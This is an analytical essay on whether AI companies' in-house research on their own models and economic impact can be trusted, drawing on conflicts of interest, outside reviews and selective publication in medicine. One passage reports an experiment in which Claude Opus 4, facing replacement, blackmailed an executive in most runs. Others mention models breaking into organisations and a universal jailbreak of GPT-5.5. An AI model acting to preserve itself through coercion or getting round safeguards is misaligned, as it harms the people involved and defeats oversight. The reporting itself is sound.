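The real differences between companies may be larger than the invented one. OpenAI's economists estimated in September 2025 that about 4% of messages on the consumer versions of ChatGPT concerned programming. The first Economic Index classed 37.2% of Claude queries as computing and mathematics. These numbers aren't strictly comparable, since the categories differ and OpenAI left out its business customers, but different definitions probably don't account for most of the gap. Axios noted when the Index first came out that Claude is popular with programmers, and Anthropic had warned that use of Claude might differ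 from use of other systems.

The country scores, which Anthropic calls the Anthropic AI Usage Index, have the same weakness because they count only use of Claude.ai. Nigeria's score of 0.2 could mean that Nigerians use little AI or that they use another company's AI.

Collecting more Claude conversations would not solve the problem, because they would still come only from Claude's customers. A researcher needs figures from several companies, or a survey of the whole population. Companies are unlikely to give their records to a competitor's research institute, so an outside body is in a better position to combine them. The second premise therefore looks weak for questions about AI use in general, and outsiders with a little data from each company could well do better than insiders with all the data from one.

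The R&D Automation Index covers only Anthropic, so it is not a figure for the whole industry. Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, said in April 2026 that AI generated 75% of new code at Google, up from 50% the previous autumn. That figure isn't comparable with Anthropic's 26%, which is a share of research and engineering tasks. Anthropic acknowledges that the industry has no standard method yet for measuring how much of this work AI does. Campbell (2026) writes in *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work* that other laboratories could produce the same index and have third parties validate it.

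### Claude as the judge of Claude

In both indexes, Claude itself decides which task a conversation belongs to, whether Claude succeeded, and whether it led a piece of research or only helped. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* lists the use of AI systems to evaluate AI-generated work among the difficulties Anthropic admits. If Claude tends to rate failed answers as successful, its measured success rate will be too high in every edition. A second copy of Claude may well make the same mistake, so the separate grader in the R&D Automation Index is a limited safeguard.

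Anthropic's test of Clio gives some evidence of how Claude's judgements compare with another system's. The test compared the groups of conversations that Clio rated as concerning with those that Anthropic's existing safety filters flagged. The two sets of ratings had a correlation of 0.71, where 1 would be perfect. In some of the disagreements, Clio had caught harmful translation requests that the filters missed. But the test measured how well Clio detects misuse, which is a different skill from judging whether a spreadsheet is correct.

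The model that classifies the conversations also changes over time. Anthropic wrote in 2024 that it planned to use the latest Claude models in Clio as they became available. A newer model may put the same conversation in a different category, so part of the change between editions may come from the model rather than the users. Anthropic could check this by having the new model rate an old sample again, or by having people rate a few thousand conversations. The second premise is most convincing here, because outsiders can't run either check without the conversations.

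Definitions change as well. In the January 2026 edition, Anthropic estimated that Claude could add 1.8 percentage points a year to American productivity growth, counting only the time Claude saves on each task. When Anthropic allowed for the tasks at which Claude fails, the estimate fell to 1.2 points using data from Claude.ai and 1.0 using data from the API. The Decoder reported that Anthropic had cut its forecast in half, although nothing in the economy had changed between the two calculations. The lower figures are probably better, but a reader who saw only the higher one had no way of knowing how much it depended on assuming that Claude always succeeds.

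### What outsiders found when they checked

Insiders do not always interpret their own evidence best. Anthropic's Risk Report of February 2026 relied partly on its staff survey to argue that its models could not yet automate its research. METR (2026) reviewed the report in May and found that it did not adequately support this conclusion. METR criticised the survey's small size and the coarseness and framing of its questions, and added that METR's own earlier research had shown how hard it is to get accurate answers to such questions. In an experiment METR published in 2025, 16 experienced open-source programmers took 19% longer on their tasks when they could use AI tools, but afterwards believed that the tools had made them 20% faster. AI coding tools have improved greatly since then, so the experiment is a poor guide to how useful they are now, but it is still good evidence that people misjudge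 how much the tools help them.

A similar dispute followed the release of Mythos, which Anthropic's staff credited with making them about four times as productive. Anthropic estimated that staff productivity would have to rise about 40-fold to double the company's overall rate of progress. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* offers a guess that progress would double if staff worked about five times as fast. It adds that a model from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, seems to imply about eight times. The title suggests doubt about the fourfold figure too. The analysis relied only on what Anthropic had published.

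Later evidence fits his view a little better than Anthropic's. By October, staff in informal Slack polls reported that the newest internal model made them about 12 times as productive, while METR thought the company's progress had roughly doubled. So even if the staff were right, progress doubled with much less than a 40-fold gain in productivity. The staff probably overestimated their gain, so the true figure would be closer to Redwood's. This comparison is only suggestive. METR treated the polls as very weak evidence, because people answered them quickly and because a faster employee doesn't make the whole company faster by the same amount.

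METR's assessment is the best available test of the second premise, because it gave outsiders much the same evidence as insiders. METR's researchers saw measurements from training, computing budgets, scores for unreleased models and forecasts for future ones, and they interviewed the staff responsible. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, later wrote that many of METR's conclusions matched his own, in a post reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). Outsiders with wide access could therefore make this kind of assessment.

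But METR also reported that its understanding of possible bottlenecks, such as shortages of data or computing power, changed several times as it received more detailed information. If Anthropic had stopped sharing documents after the first batch, METR might have published a different view. The premise is right about outsiders who receive only a small part of the evidence, but wrong if it means that researchers must be employees.

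Independent tests on related questions are harder to compare. According to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, the group tried six models in November 2026, including Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, on real tasks from its own work, and none met the standard it expects of an employee. This is consistent with Anthropic's claim that Claude leads 26% of its research work, since a model that "leads" still has a human supervisor who can correct it, and Anthropic's staff use stronger models than Epoch could get. Epoch also tested only its own kind of work, so its result is no easier to generalise than Anthropic's. At most, it is a reason not to take "leads" to mean that Claude replaces human researchers.

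### Whether the findings arrive intact

The third premise, that what insiders learn reaches the public undistorted, is the hardest to test, because the tester must have seen both what the company knows and what it published. METR has done this once, when it read the public and private versions of Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report, along with other internal data. It found that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring", according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe from the mid-July models was low, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

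One case is not enough to decide the matter. Anthropic may have made an honest mistake, since both its researchers and METR's were unsure how to read the evidence. It also let METR publish the criticism. The January productivity estimate is a small point in the company's favour, as Anthropic lowered its own figure and published the result. But Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, so readers have to rely heavily on METR's judgement. McCandlish accepted that the redactions make the work harder to check, but defended them by saying that the details were commercially sensitive and could show other developers how to go faster.

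More comparisons of the private and public versions of reports would help, especially if outsiders chose the reports. A dated list of the studies an institute begins would also help, because readers could see how many are never published and look for signs of selective publication. Anthropic has released the data for its Economic Index, so anyone can redo the calculations. Outsiders can't redo the matching of conversations to tasks because the conversations are private, but an auditor with access to a sample could.

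Regularly published figures offer another test. Anthropic says it will keep publishing measurements from inside the company, including the share of its AI research computing that goes to safety, which was about 6% in a sample week in July 2026. If that share falls sharply, readers can check whether the next report still includes it and calculates it the same way.

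## Conflicts of interest and how they act on research

METR found that Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report understated how fast the company's research was accelerating, but the finding doesn't establish why. Anthropic may have misread difficult evidence. Critics of in-house institutes don't have to show that anyone meant to mislead the public, because their complaint is that the researchers have a conflict of interest, since the company that pays them stands to gain or lose by what they find.

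### What counts as a conflict

The usual definition of a conflict of interest comes from medicine. In *Understanding financial conflicts of interest* (1993), published in the New England Journal of Medicine, the political theorist Dennis Thompson defined it as a set of conditions in which a secondary interest tends to unduly influence professional judgement about a primary interest. His examples, quoted in Spevick's *Financial Conflicts of Interest in Biomedical Research* (2003), were a patient's welfare or the validity of research as the primary interest and financial gain as the secondary one. The US Institute of Medicine's 2009 report on the subject, in the chapter *Principles for Identifying and Assessing Conflicts of Interest*, defined a conflict slightly differently, as circumstances that create a risk of undue influence.

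Under this definition, a researcher can have a conflict of interest without acting on it, so saying that someone has one is not an accusation. The secondary interest is usually legitimate, and it may be promotion or recognition as well as money. Rules focus on money because it is easier to measure, although the Institute of Medicine did not consider it more corrupting than other interests.

People told they have a conflict of interest often reply that they would never let money affect their work. Clark replied this way when he told Field that the co-founders share similar values about disclosure. Amodei did too on the day Anthropic's shares began trading, when he promised that "We will not bend to either business or political pressure," according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*. Both men may be sincere, but the Institute of Medicine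 argues that outsiders can rarely establish anyone's motives and that money can influence people without their noticing. It also rejects judging the results instead, because most of the people affected can't assess them, and those who can may do so too late. That argument is even stronger at AI companies, where much of the evidence is private.

### The researcher's conflict and the company's

An in-house researcher has a salary to lose and, in most cases, a stake in the company. At Anthropic, outstanding options held by employees and others were worth $98.2 billion on 30 June 2026, after deducting the exercise price that holders must pay to turn them into shares, according to International Business Times UK's *Anthropic's Potential $1.5T IPO Could Turn Early Employees Into Centi-Millionaires* (2026). The exercise price averaged $2.89 a share. In November Anthropic sold shares to the public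 at $83, and they first traded at $111.50 on 19 November, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026). Someone with 10,000 options at the average exercise price would have gained about $800,000 at the $83 sale price, and a 10% fall from $83 would have cost them $83,000.

The timing of share sales also affects staff incentives. Eligible staff could sell up to 10% of their holdings on the first day, and may sell a further 35% after Anthropic publishes its 2026 results. Until then, they have a particular reason to hope the share price doesn't fall. Clark and the other co-founders must wait longer, up to a year, to sell most of their shares.

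Anthropic's filing gives these figures for the company as a whole. It has too little detail on individual holdings to show how many employees have become rich, or whether an economist writing a paper at the Anthropic Institute holds shares worth $10,000 or $10 million. OpenAI also pays staff partly in shares, so the same uncertainty applies to its economists. Its part-time Economists in Residence may also have what the Institute of Medicine calls a conflict of commitment, which concerns how people divide their time and effort between two employers.

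The company would have a conflict of interest even if every researcher sold their equity. Anthropic had revenue of $16.96 billion in the third quarter of 2026 but has committed to about $895 billion of purchases and leases, nearly all for computing. That is more than 13 years of revenue at the third quarter's rate, so the company needs to grow very quickly. Research that put off customers, or persuaded legislators to restrict what it can sell, would make that growth harder. The managers who allocate the Institute's computing power and decide on hiring know this, whether or not they own equity.

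The Institute of Medicine considers some conflicts of interest more severe than others. Undue influence is more likely when the secondary interest is valuable, the relationship is long and close, and the researcher has a lot of discretion. The possible harm is greater when the work matters to many people and nobody independent checks it. In-house institutes meet most of these conditions. Their staff work for the company full-time and often have to invent their own measures, such as the R&D Automation Index, which leaves more room for influence than using an established method would. Their results matter to many people because policymakers use them. The lack of independent checking is probably the easiest of these problems to reduce, and METR has begun to do such checks.

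### Four points at which a conflict can act

A company can mislead the public without making a false statement, through its choice of research questions. *The intersections of industry with the health research enterprise* cites an analysis of projects sponsored by the food industry, in which 40% dealt with lack of exercise as a cause of ill health and 10% with highly processed food. AI companies make similar choices. Anthropic's Economic Index counts tasks, but a more worrying question for workers is whether firms that buy Claude later employ fewer people. Anthropic knows who its business customers are and could ask them. Conversations are easier to count, which is an innocent reason for the choice, but nobody outside the company can tell how much the commercial reason contributed.

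Conflicts of interest can also affect the design of a study. Most of the company-funded drug trials covered by a 2006 overview compared the drug with a placebo, another of the sponsor's own drugs or a different dose of the same drug. Even a perfectly run trial of this kind doesn't show whether the new drug is better than a competitor's. For an AI company, an important design choice is which version of a model outsiders may test. Before OpenAI released GPT-5.5 in April 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute found a universal jailbreak, a general method of getting round the model's safeguards, in only six hours of expert work. OpenAI said that it had fixed the problem and that its own campaign of outside testing had confirmed this. But the institute could not properly test the final version, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026). The public therefore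 had to rely on tests that OpenAI had arranged.

A company's interests can influence how it interprets a study even when the study is sound. Anthropic took its staff survey as evidence that its models could not yet automate its research, while METR thought the evidence was too weak. If Anthropic had concluded that its models could do so, it would have faced awkward questions about whether its precautions were still adequate. The employees who answered the survey probably also had a financial interest in the company, although there is no sign that this affected their answers.

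At the last stage, publication, the company decides what outsiders may read. Critics have accused some companies of withholding whole studies, but a company can also publish a report with parts missing. Anthropic's two reasons for cutting text from its 2025 sabotage report were to protect commercially sensitive information and to prevent misuse. Only the first involves a conflict of interest. The second is what the Institute of Medicine would call a conflict of obligation, in which two primary interests compete, as when a doctor must choose between keeping a patient's confidence and protecting someone the patient might infect.

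### Which way the bias would run

The sponsor of a drug trial has an obvious preferred result, but an AI company's preferred result depends on its audience. Customers and investors like to hear that its models can do a great deal, while voters may respond to the same news by demanding restrictions, especially if it concerns their jobs. Anthropic's prospectus effectively put its potential market at $40 trillion, according to Mint's *The biggest takeaways from Anthropic’s IPO prospectus*. The figure is Anthropic's estimate of the economic value of all the work that the world's "knowledge workers" did in 2025, so it can attract investors and also worry the workers whose jobs it covers.

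Anthropic therefore has a reason to play down job losses and other harms. thezvi, who read the prospectus closely, thought the company had played down the danger of AI "quite a lot" and tried to sound like a normal company. But International Business Times Australia's *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns of Uninsurable Catastrophic AI Incident* reports that the risk factors run to about 94 pages and include an AI catastrophe so costly that Anthropic could not insure against it. Companies list risks partly to protect themselves from lawsuits, so the length of the list is only weak evidence of candor.

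Anthropic's rivals more often accuse it of exaggerating the risks of AI than of downplaying them. In April 2026, shortly after Anthropic withheld Mythos from general release, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said on the Core Memory podcast that "fear-based marketing" was probably the most effective way to justify one company's control of AI. He compared it to telling people you are about to drop a bomb on them, then offering to sell them a shelter for $100 million. Altman had a conflict of interest too. OpenAI was selling the general public GPT-5.5, which was nearly as good at cyberattacks as Mythos, so he had a commercial reason to make Anthropic's caution look like a sales technique.

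People other than competitors have made the charge too. A commentary published by CNN (2025) argued that Amodei's warnings about jobs felt "more like an ad than a PSA" (a public service announcement), and that he ought to show how AI could be so destructive. Serazio (2026) argued in *AI might “kill us all.” That’s still a savvy sales pitch* that warnings of human extinction also advertise how powerful the technology is. Jensen Huang, who runs the chip company Nvidia, called the idea that AI would wipe out half of all jobs "ridiculous", but he sells chips to AI companies and has his own reasons to want the public to stay calm.

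Amodei has answered his critics in general, without naming Altman. In a Bloomberg interview reported in The News International's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei fires back at AI ‘doom marketing’ critics* (2026), he said that he always discusses ways to address the risks, such as tax policy, and blamed three-second clips on social media for making his warnings look like a stunt. In August he wrote that his messaging had covered risks and benefits about equally. He said the fairer criticism was that AI companies had not yet delivered the benefits they promised (The Indian Express' *Anthropic’s Dario Amodei defends AI warnings* (2026)). These replies address the tone of his warnings, but even balanced warnings can help sell the company's product.

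A better defence is that the warnings seem to have harmed Anthropic. Ars Technica's *How Anthropic may have talked itself into an AI export ban* (2026) describes a Financial Times count of words about risk, regulation or restrictions in both companies' public statements in 2026. Anthropic and Amodei used 5 per 1,000 words, and OpenAI and Altman used 0.6. That June, the US government barred foreign nationals from using Anthropic's newest models, and some technologists blamed the company's own warnings. If they were right, the warnings lost Anthropic customers and are less likely to have been only marketing, though marketing can backfire.

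The few errors that outsiders have been able to check included both overestimates and underestimates. Anthropic's staff probably overestimated how much more productive Mythos made them, while the company's August report understated the acceleration of its research. Readers therefore can't correct for bias by adjusting every figure in the same direction, and have to consider which audience each finding would please.

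### Evidence from drug trials and other fields

The best measurements of how sponsorship affects research come from medicine. In 2017 Lundh, Lexchin and colleagues updated *Industry sponsorship and research outcome*, a review for Cochrane, an international network that reviews medical evidence. They looked for papers that compared company-sponsored studies of drugs and medical devices with studies funded in other ways. They found 75, which together compared more than 8,000 trials, according to *Epistemic Corruption, the Pharmaceutical Industry, and the Body of Medical Science*. They pooled the results as risk ratios, where 1 means that the outcome was equally common in both groups.

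| Outcome, sponsored compared with other studies | Risk ratio | 95% confidence interval | Papers pooled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Results on whether the product works favour it | 1.27 | 1.17 to 1.37 | 25 |
| Overall conclusions favour the product | 1.34 | 1.19 to 1.51 | 29 |
| Results on harms favour the product | 1.37 | 0.64 to 2.93 | 4 |
| Conclusions agree with the study's own results | 0.83 | 0.70 to 0.98 | 6 |
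| Low risk of bias from blinding | 1.25 | 1.05 to 1.50 | 13 |

If half of the independent studies found that a drug worked, the first ratio would imply that about 64% of the sponsored ones did. Lundh and colleagues rated the quality of this evidence as moderate, the evidence on conclusions as low, and the evidence on harms as very low. The confidence interval for harms is so wide that sponsorship could make reports of harm either rarer or more common.

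The last two rows matter most for AI. Sponsored studies were better at blinding, which means keeping patients or doctors from knowing who receives the treatment, and the reviewers found no difference on the other standard checks. A reader who checked only the methods would not have suspected anything, yet the sponsored studies produced more favourable results, and their conclusions matched those results less often. The reviewers concluded that there is an industry bias that the usual checklists can't explain. Those checks can miss the choice of comparison drug, for example. Companies may also mainly test drugs they already expect to work, which would raise their success rate without any bias in the research, and a comparison of published studies can't easily rule this out.

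Results from other fields vary. Katan (2007), in *Does Industry Sponsorship Undermine the Integrity of Nutrition Research?*, discusses a study of 206 publications on milk, soft drinks and fruit juice. The odds of a favourable result were four to eight times higher when the drinks industry paid for the work. The difference is smaller in percentages. If half of the independent papers were favourable, fourfold odds would mean that 80% of the industry's papers were, and eightfold odds 89%. That is still a bigger gap than in the drug trials. None of the 16 interventional studies paid for wholly by industry reported an unfavourable result, compared with 7 of the 19 others. In surgery, *Association of industry sponsorship and positive outcome in randomised controlled trials* reports that five studies found a link between sponsorship and positive results and six did not.

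Applying the figure of 1.27 to AI companies would be a mistake. Researchers can measure the effect in medicine because most trial reports name their funders and trials in the same area are similar enough to compare. Research by AI companies on their own data has no such comparison group, since outsiders often can't run the same study. The direction of the bias is also clearer in medicine. *How Basic Scientists Help the Pharmaceutical Industry Market Drugs* notes that even in medicine, the evidence is much better for clinical trials than for basic science.

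Sponsors' interests can affect research that passes the ordinary tests of quality, and that general finding does carry over to AI companies. Clinical trials also have protections that in-house AI research mostly lacks. For example, trials that companies submit for approval in the United States must have some independent oversight. If sponsorship makes a difference despite such protections, it probably makes one at AI companies too, although nobody knows how much.

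### Industry ties in AI research

Studies of AI research have mostly counted ties to industry and have rarely tested their effect on results. *The Grey Hoodie Project* (2021), by Mohamed Abdalla and Moustafa Abdalla, compares large technology companies' funding of universities with the tobacco industry's. At four leading North American universities, it found that more than half of the computer science professors whose funding could be traced had received money from large technology companies. The study predates the current boom, and it did not show that funded professors reached different conclusions from the others. Its comparison with tobacco rests on similar tactics rather than on measured bias.

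*Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (2025), by Ilan Strauss, Isobel Moure and colleagues, came closer to measuring an effect. It compared papers on safety and reliability from five companies, including Anthropic and OpenAI, with papers from six American universities. The companies increasingly studied how to align and test models before release, and gave less attention to problems that appear after release, such as biased answers. This fits the worry about the choice of question, because problems after release are the ones that embarrass a company with its customers. A more ordinary explanation is that the companies have the unreleased models and employ people to work on them. Neither study can show whether a company's researchers and independent ones would reach different answers to the same question, which is what Lundh and colleagues measured.

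### Disclosure, recusal and limits on shares

The usual remedy is disclosure. The Institute of Medicine considers it necessary in most cases but not sufficient, and medical authors largely ignored it for years after journals began to require it. For an in-house institute, readers already know the most important fact, which is who employs the researchers. A declaration of shareholdings would add something, particularly if it gave amounts. The Institute of Medicine warns against vague reports, such as one that lists a $200,000 payment as "over $20,000". But disclosure doesn't change the research itself, and it works best when readers know in which direction to adjust, which is often not the case with AI companies.

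Recusal, in which a person with a conflict leaves a decision to someone without one, suits a committee with one conflicted member. In an in-house institute, the colleague who takes over has the same employer and probably the same kind of shares, so recusal achieves very little unless the decision goes to someone outside the company's staff. One candidate is Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees Anthropic intends to be "financially disinterested", according to the prospectus. The trustees already helped to draw up the Institute's research agenda.

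Anthropic could apply the same principle to its researchers by paying them only in cash, not shares. That would remove the most measurable part of their conflict of interest, but they would give up a lot of money, and some of the best candidates would presumably go elsewhere. A milder rule would let them keep their shares but sell only on dates fixed well in advance, so that nobody could gain by choosing when to publish. Now that the shares are traded, an unpublished finding could also move their price, which gives the company's lawyers a new reason to read it first.

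The Institute of Medicine allows people with conflicts to take part in research when the benefits outweigh the risks. Its example is a scientist who holds the patent on a promising discovery and whose help is necessary to make the product safely. Defenders of in-house institutes could make the same argument for researchers who need private data, but the Institute of Medicine meant such cases to be exceptional and expected safeguards. Limits on shareholding would not be enough by themselves, because a researcher paid entirely in cash could still lose access to the data, or the job, after publishing something the company disliked.

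## Cases of withheld or disputed research

Former employees of several technology companies have accused them of holding back research or making it too hard to publish. The companies usually deny it or give another explanation. Outsiders can rarely settle these disputes, because the evidence is typically an unpublished paper or an internal message.

### OpenAI's Economic Research team

In December 2025, WIRED reported that OpenAI had become "more guarded" about publishing research on AI's possible economic harms, such as job losses. WIRED's four unnamed sources said that at least two members of the Economic Research team had quit in frustration over the change, according to Landymore's *OpenAI Researcher Quits, Saying Company Is Hiding the Truth*. One of them, the economist Tom Cunningham, left in September 2025. In a farewell message to colleagues, he described a tension between doing serious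 research and serving as OpenAI's "de facto advocacy arm", according to eWeek's *OpenAI Researcher Leaves, Accusing Company of Silencing Research* (2025). Landymore's paraphrase, that the team was acting like a "propaganda arm", is stronger than the message as eWeek quotes it.

Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, responded on the company's Slack shortly after Cunningham left. He wrote that he did not want to avoid "hard subjects", but that people expected OpenAI "to take agency for the outcomes" because it was the leading company putting AI into the world as well as a research institution. In Landymore's account, Kwon wanted the company to build solutions and not only publish research on the problems. This is a good argument for doing more than research, but it doesn't settle what should happen to findings about problems that have no solution yet. If OpenAI's economists found that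 AI was reducing the hiring of graduates, for example, the company might not be able to build anything to fix it. Kwon didn't say that such a finding would have to wait, but a cautious manager could easily read his message that way.

In response, OpenAI spokesman Rob Friedlander told WIRED that the company had expanded its economic research since hiring Aaron Chatterji as chief economist, and that the team's work helps people understand where benefits are emerging and where disruption may arise. The team may well have grown, but the company could publish more papers every year and still hold back the ones it dislikes.

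None of the accounts names a particular study that OpenAI blocked. An economist who had worked with the company told WIRED anonymously that OpenAI was increasingly publishing work that glorified its own technology. Other insiders cited a report that AI saves users 40 to 60 minutes a day as an example of the positive findings OpenAI preferred. Cunningham had co-authored OpenAI research on how people use ChatGPT, according to METR's staff page *Tom Cunningham*, so his complaint was presumably about the team's direction, not everything it had produced. He now works at METR, which checks AI companies' claims, and has a professional reason to think such checks are necessary.

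The team had moved within the company before he left. It had belonged to AGI Readiness, a group that advised on whether OpenAI and the world were prepared for artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do most kinds of work as well as people. OpenAI disbanded that group in October 2024 and spread its staff among other teams, as Fortune (2024) reported, and the economists moved to Chatterji. By the time of the WIRED article, Chatterji reported to Chris Lehane, the chief global affairs officer, according to Gizmodo's *OpenAI Accused of Self-Censoring Research That Paints AI In a Bad Light*. Lehane is a specialist in damage control who worked for President Bill Clinton and later for Airbnb and Coinbase. The executive responsible for OpenAI's reputation therefore also supervised the head of its research on economic harm, though this doesn't prove that Lehane or anyone else blocked a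 paper.

The Irish Times' *OpenAI’s ChatGPT push triggers senior staff exits* (2026) gave another explanation for Cunningham's departure, listing him among senior staff who left because OpenAI was moving resources from long-term research to ChatGPT. Ten current and former employees described that shift. Mark Chen, the chief research officer, rejected their account, saying that long-term research still received most of the company's computing power and investment. Both explanations could be true, since a company can lose interest in research that doesn't help its main product without objecting to any particular result. Researchers at OpenAI have to apply to top executives for computing "credits", and several people said that applications unrelated to language models often failed or brought too few credits to test an idea, in which case there would be no result to withhold.

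Pamela Mishkin, who led OpenAI's Economic Research team for a time and left the company in May 2026, later criticized the choice of research questions. She told Tiku (2026), in *Why tech companies are poaching top economists*, that AI companies sometimes concentrate on a future "where every worker gets automated one day" and then pay less attention to worse jobs, or to employers using AI as a reason to restructure their workforce. She had pushed OpenAI to share its data on how people use ChatGPT. Her criticism is easier to check than WIRED's report because anyone can read the team's publications and see which questions they cover.

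### Disputes at other companies and earlier at OpenAI

When Miles Brundage, who led AGI Readiness at OpenAI, left the company in October 2024, he gave his reasons in a public post, *Why I'm Leaving OpenAI and What I'm Doing Next*. He had been there for years, first as a research scientist and then as head of policy research. He wrote that OpenAI had become so prominent, and its work had to get past so many kinds of reviewer, that he struggled to publish on every subject he cared about. He accepted that some limits on publishing are reasonable in industry, and he had helped to write OpenAI's own rules, but for him the constraints had "become too much". OpenAI said that it fully supported his decision to do policy research outside the industry. The constraints he described could arise without anyone setting out to suppress bad news, because a paper on a sensitive subject will meet more objections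 than one on a dull subject if a lawyer, a policy manager and a press officer can each ask for changes.

Google faced a more public dispute in December 2020 over a paper on the risks of large language models. Timnit Gebru, who co-led Google's Ethical AI team, had written it with colleagues and outside academics. Google asked her to withdraw the paper or remove its employees' names. She set conditions for agreeing and said that if Google did not meet them, she would discuss a date for leaving. Google treated this as a resignation, but Gebru said the company had fired her. Jeff Dean, who ran Google's AI research, said the paper ignored relevant work and that the authors had submitted it for review only a day before the deadline, rather than the usual two weeks. The paper appeared the following March, because Google could not stop the outside authors from publishing it.

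Reuters reported later in December that Google had introduced an extra review for "sensitive topics" that year. Researchers had to consult the legal, policy and public relations teams before working on subjects such as face analysis or sorting people by race, gender or political affiliation. Reuters also found at least three cases in which managers had asked researchers not to present Google's technology in a negative light. In one, a manager told them to "take great care to strike a positive tone". Dean said the company was working to improve its review process. The evidence about Google is stronger than in the OpenAI case because Reuters had seen internal documents about the policy.

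The Financial Times, citing seven current and former research scientists, reported in April 2025 that Google DeepMind had made it harder for its researchers to publish. The company had introduced a six-month embargo on "strategic" papers about generative AI, and researchers had to persuade several members of staff before they could publish. One of the scientists said the company would probably not publish a paper that made its Gemini model look worse than its rivals. Google DeepMind replied that it was updating its policies while preserving its teams' ability to publish. An embargo has the obvious commercial purpose of protecting trade secrets, since Google's competitors built their chatbots on research it had published. But it also gives managers time to consider whether a paper is embarrassing.

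Among these cases, outsiders have learned the most about Meta's unpublished research on teenagers. In September 2021 The Wall Street Journal published internal research that Frances Haugen, a former product manager at the company, then called Facebook, had copied before leaving. One presentation reported that 32% of teenage girls said that when they felt bad about their bodies, Instagram made them feel worse. The company answered that the newspaper had misrepresented the work. It said that on 11 of the 12 problems studied, all except body image, girls who were struggling were more likely to say that Instagram helped than that it made things worse. It then published two of the presentations with its own notes. Surveys like these can't establish that Instagram caused the girls' unhappiness, and the company's point about the other 11 problems is fair. But parents and researchers could not judge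 the research for themselves until after the leak. Tiku notes that employees have made similar allegations about YouTube.

The most recent allegation is the hardest to check. Brad Carson, a former university president, told Tiku that former academics had sent him policy papers that their new employers in the technology industry would not let them publish. He declined to name the firms. Carson isn't an obvious enemy of the industry, since he chairs a political fundraising group backed by Anthropic and by employees of leading AI companies. He said he didn't really blame the companies, because "they're not in the business of truth-telling". Without the papers or the firms' names, readers can't tell whether the employers were hiding bad news, protecting secrets or rejecting weak work.

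### Unwelcome findings that companies did publish

Companies also publish findings that don't suit them. In September 2025 OpenAI released GDPval, a test of AI models on work tasks from 44 occupations, and reported that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 performed best. The following month OpenAI estimated that 0.15% of ChatGPT's users in a given week, or about 1.2 million of roughly 800 million at the time, had conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. OpenAI was facing a lawsuit over the suicide of a teenage user, and it published the estimate together with a model update that it said handled such conversations better. Announcing the problem alongside its own solution was close to what Kwon had recommended.

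Anthropic has disclosed that its bioweapon filters failed and that its models broke into real organisations. In June 2025 it published an experiment in which models, acting as a company's email assistant, learned that they were about to be replaced and that the executive responsible was having an affair. Claude Opus 4 tried to blackmail the executive in 96% of the runs. Jack Clark told the podcast Odd Lots in May 2026 that Anthropic's research produces "better data for the world", including when the findings are negative.

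In September 2026, Anthropic said that AI had not produced a sustained doubling of its development speed. This is a weak example of a company publishing against its own interest. Some investors would have welcomed a doubling, but it would also have crossed the company's own threshold for concern, and METR gave a higher estimate a month later.

### Why published work can't show what is missing

When a company publishes some unwelcome findings, readers can tell that it doesn't withhold all of them, but they learn little about how many it withholds. Suppose a company's institute carries out 20 studies, ten with results that the company welcomes and ten with results that it doesn't. The company publishes nine of the welcome studies and three of the unwelcome ones.

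| Result | Carried out | Published | Withheld |
|---|---|---|---|
| Welcome | 10 | 9 | 1 |
| Unwelcome | 10 | 3 | 7 |
| Total | 20 | 12 | 8 |

A reader finds 12 papers from one company, of which 3, or 25%, report unwelcome results, although the true share is 50%. Every paper may be accurate and well designed, so checking them one by one would not reveal the problem. If a second company carried out only 12 studies, got 9 welcome results and 3 unwelcome ones, and published them all, its list of publications would match the first company's, and nobody could tell from the lists which company had withheld results.

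The general relationship is easiest to see in odds, the number of unwelcome studies for each welcome one:

published odds = true odds × (publication rate of unwelcome studies ÷ publication rate of welcome studies)

In the example, the true odds of unwelcome to welcome findings are 1, and the company publishes 30% of the unwelcome findings and 90% of the welcome ones. The published odds are therefore one third, or one unwelcome paper for every three welcome ones. A reader can work out the published odds by counting papers, but doesn't know the true odds or the two rates. If the company published half of each kind, the reader would see five welcome papers and five unwelcome ones and would get the right impression from an incomplete record. Selective publication, which means releasing welcome and unwelcome findings at different rates, causes the distortion.

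Selective publication has happened on a large scale in medicine. In 2008 Erick Turner and colleagues, writing in the New England Journal of Medicine, compared published studies of 12 antidepressants with US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) records of all the trials that companies had registered with the agency. The FDA had judged 38 of the 74 trials positive, and 37 of those were published. Of the 36 it judged negative or questionable, 22 were never published, 11 were published in a way that made the result look positive, and 3 were published as negative or questionable. As a result, 94% of the published trials appeared positive, while the FDA had judged 51% of all the trials positive.

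The invented example sorts studies into published and withheld, which leaves out cases like the 11 rewritten antidepressant trials. Journals published these trials, but readers could not see that the results were disappointing. An AI company could similarly report the hours its product saves and leave out the mistakes that workers have to correct afterwards.

### Registering studies

Turner and colleagues could work out what was missing because the FDA held a list of trials made before anyone knew the results. Public registers now serve part of the same purpose. Since 2005 leading medical journals have refused to publish a clinical trial unless the researchers registered it before enrolling the first patient. Each dated entry describes the question, the method and the main outcome. Anyone can then ask why no paper followed, or see that a paper's main outcome differs from the registered one.

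For the company in the example, a register would contain 20 entries. A reader who found only 12 papers would know that eight studies were missing, but not how they had turned out. If all eight were welcome, 3 of the 20 results would be unwelcome, or 15%. If all eight were unwelcome, the figure would be 11 out of 20, or 55%. This range is wide, but it includes the true figure of 50%. Without the register, the reader could not calculate a range and would probably take the 25% found in the 12 papers as the answer. The entries' titles might also help, because eight missing studies about job losses would be more worrying than eight on unrelated subjects.

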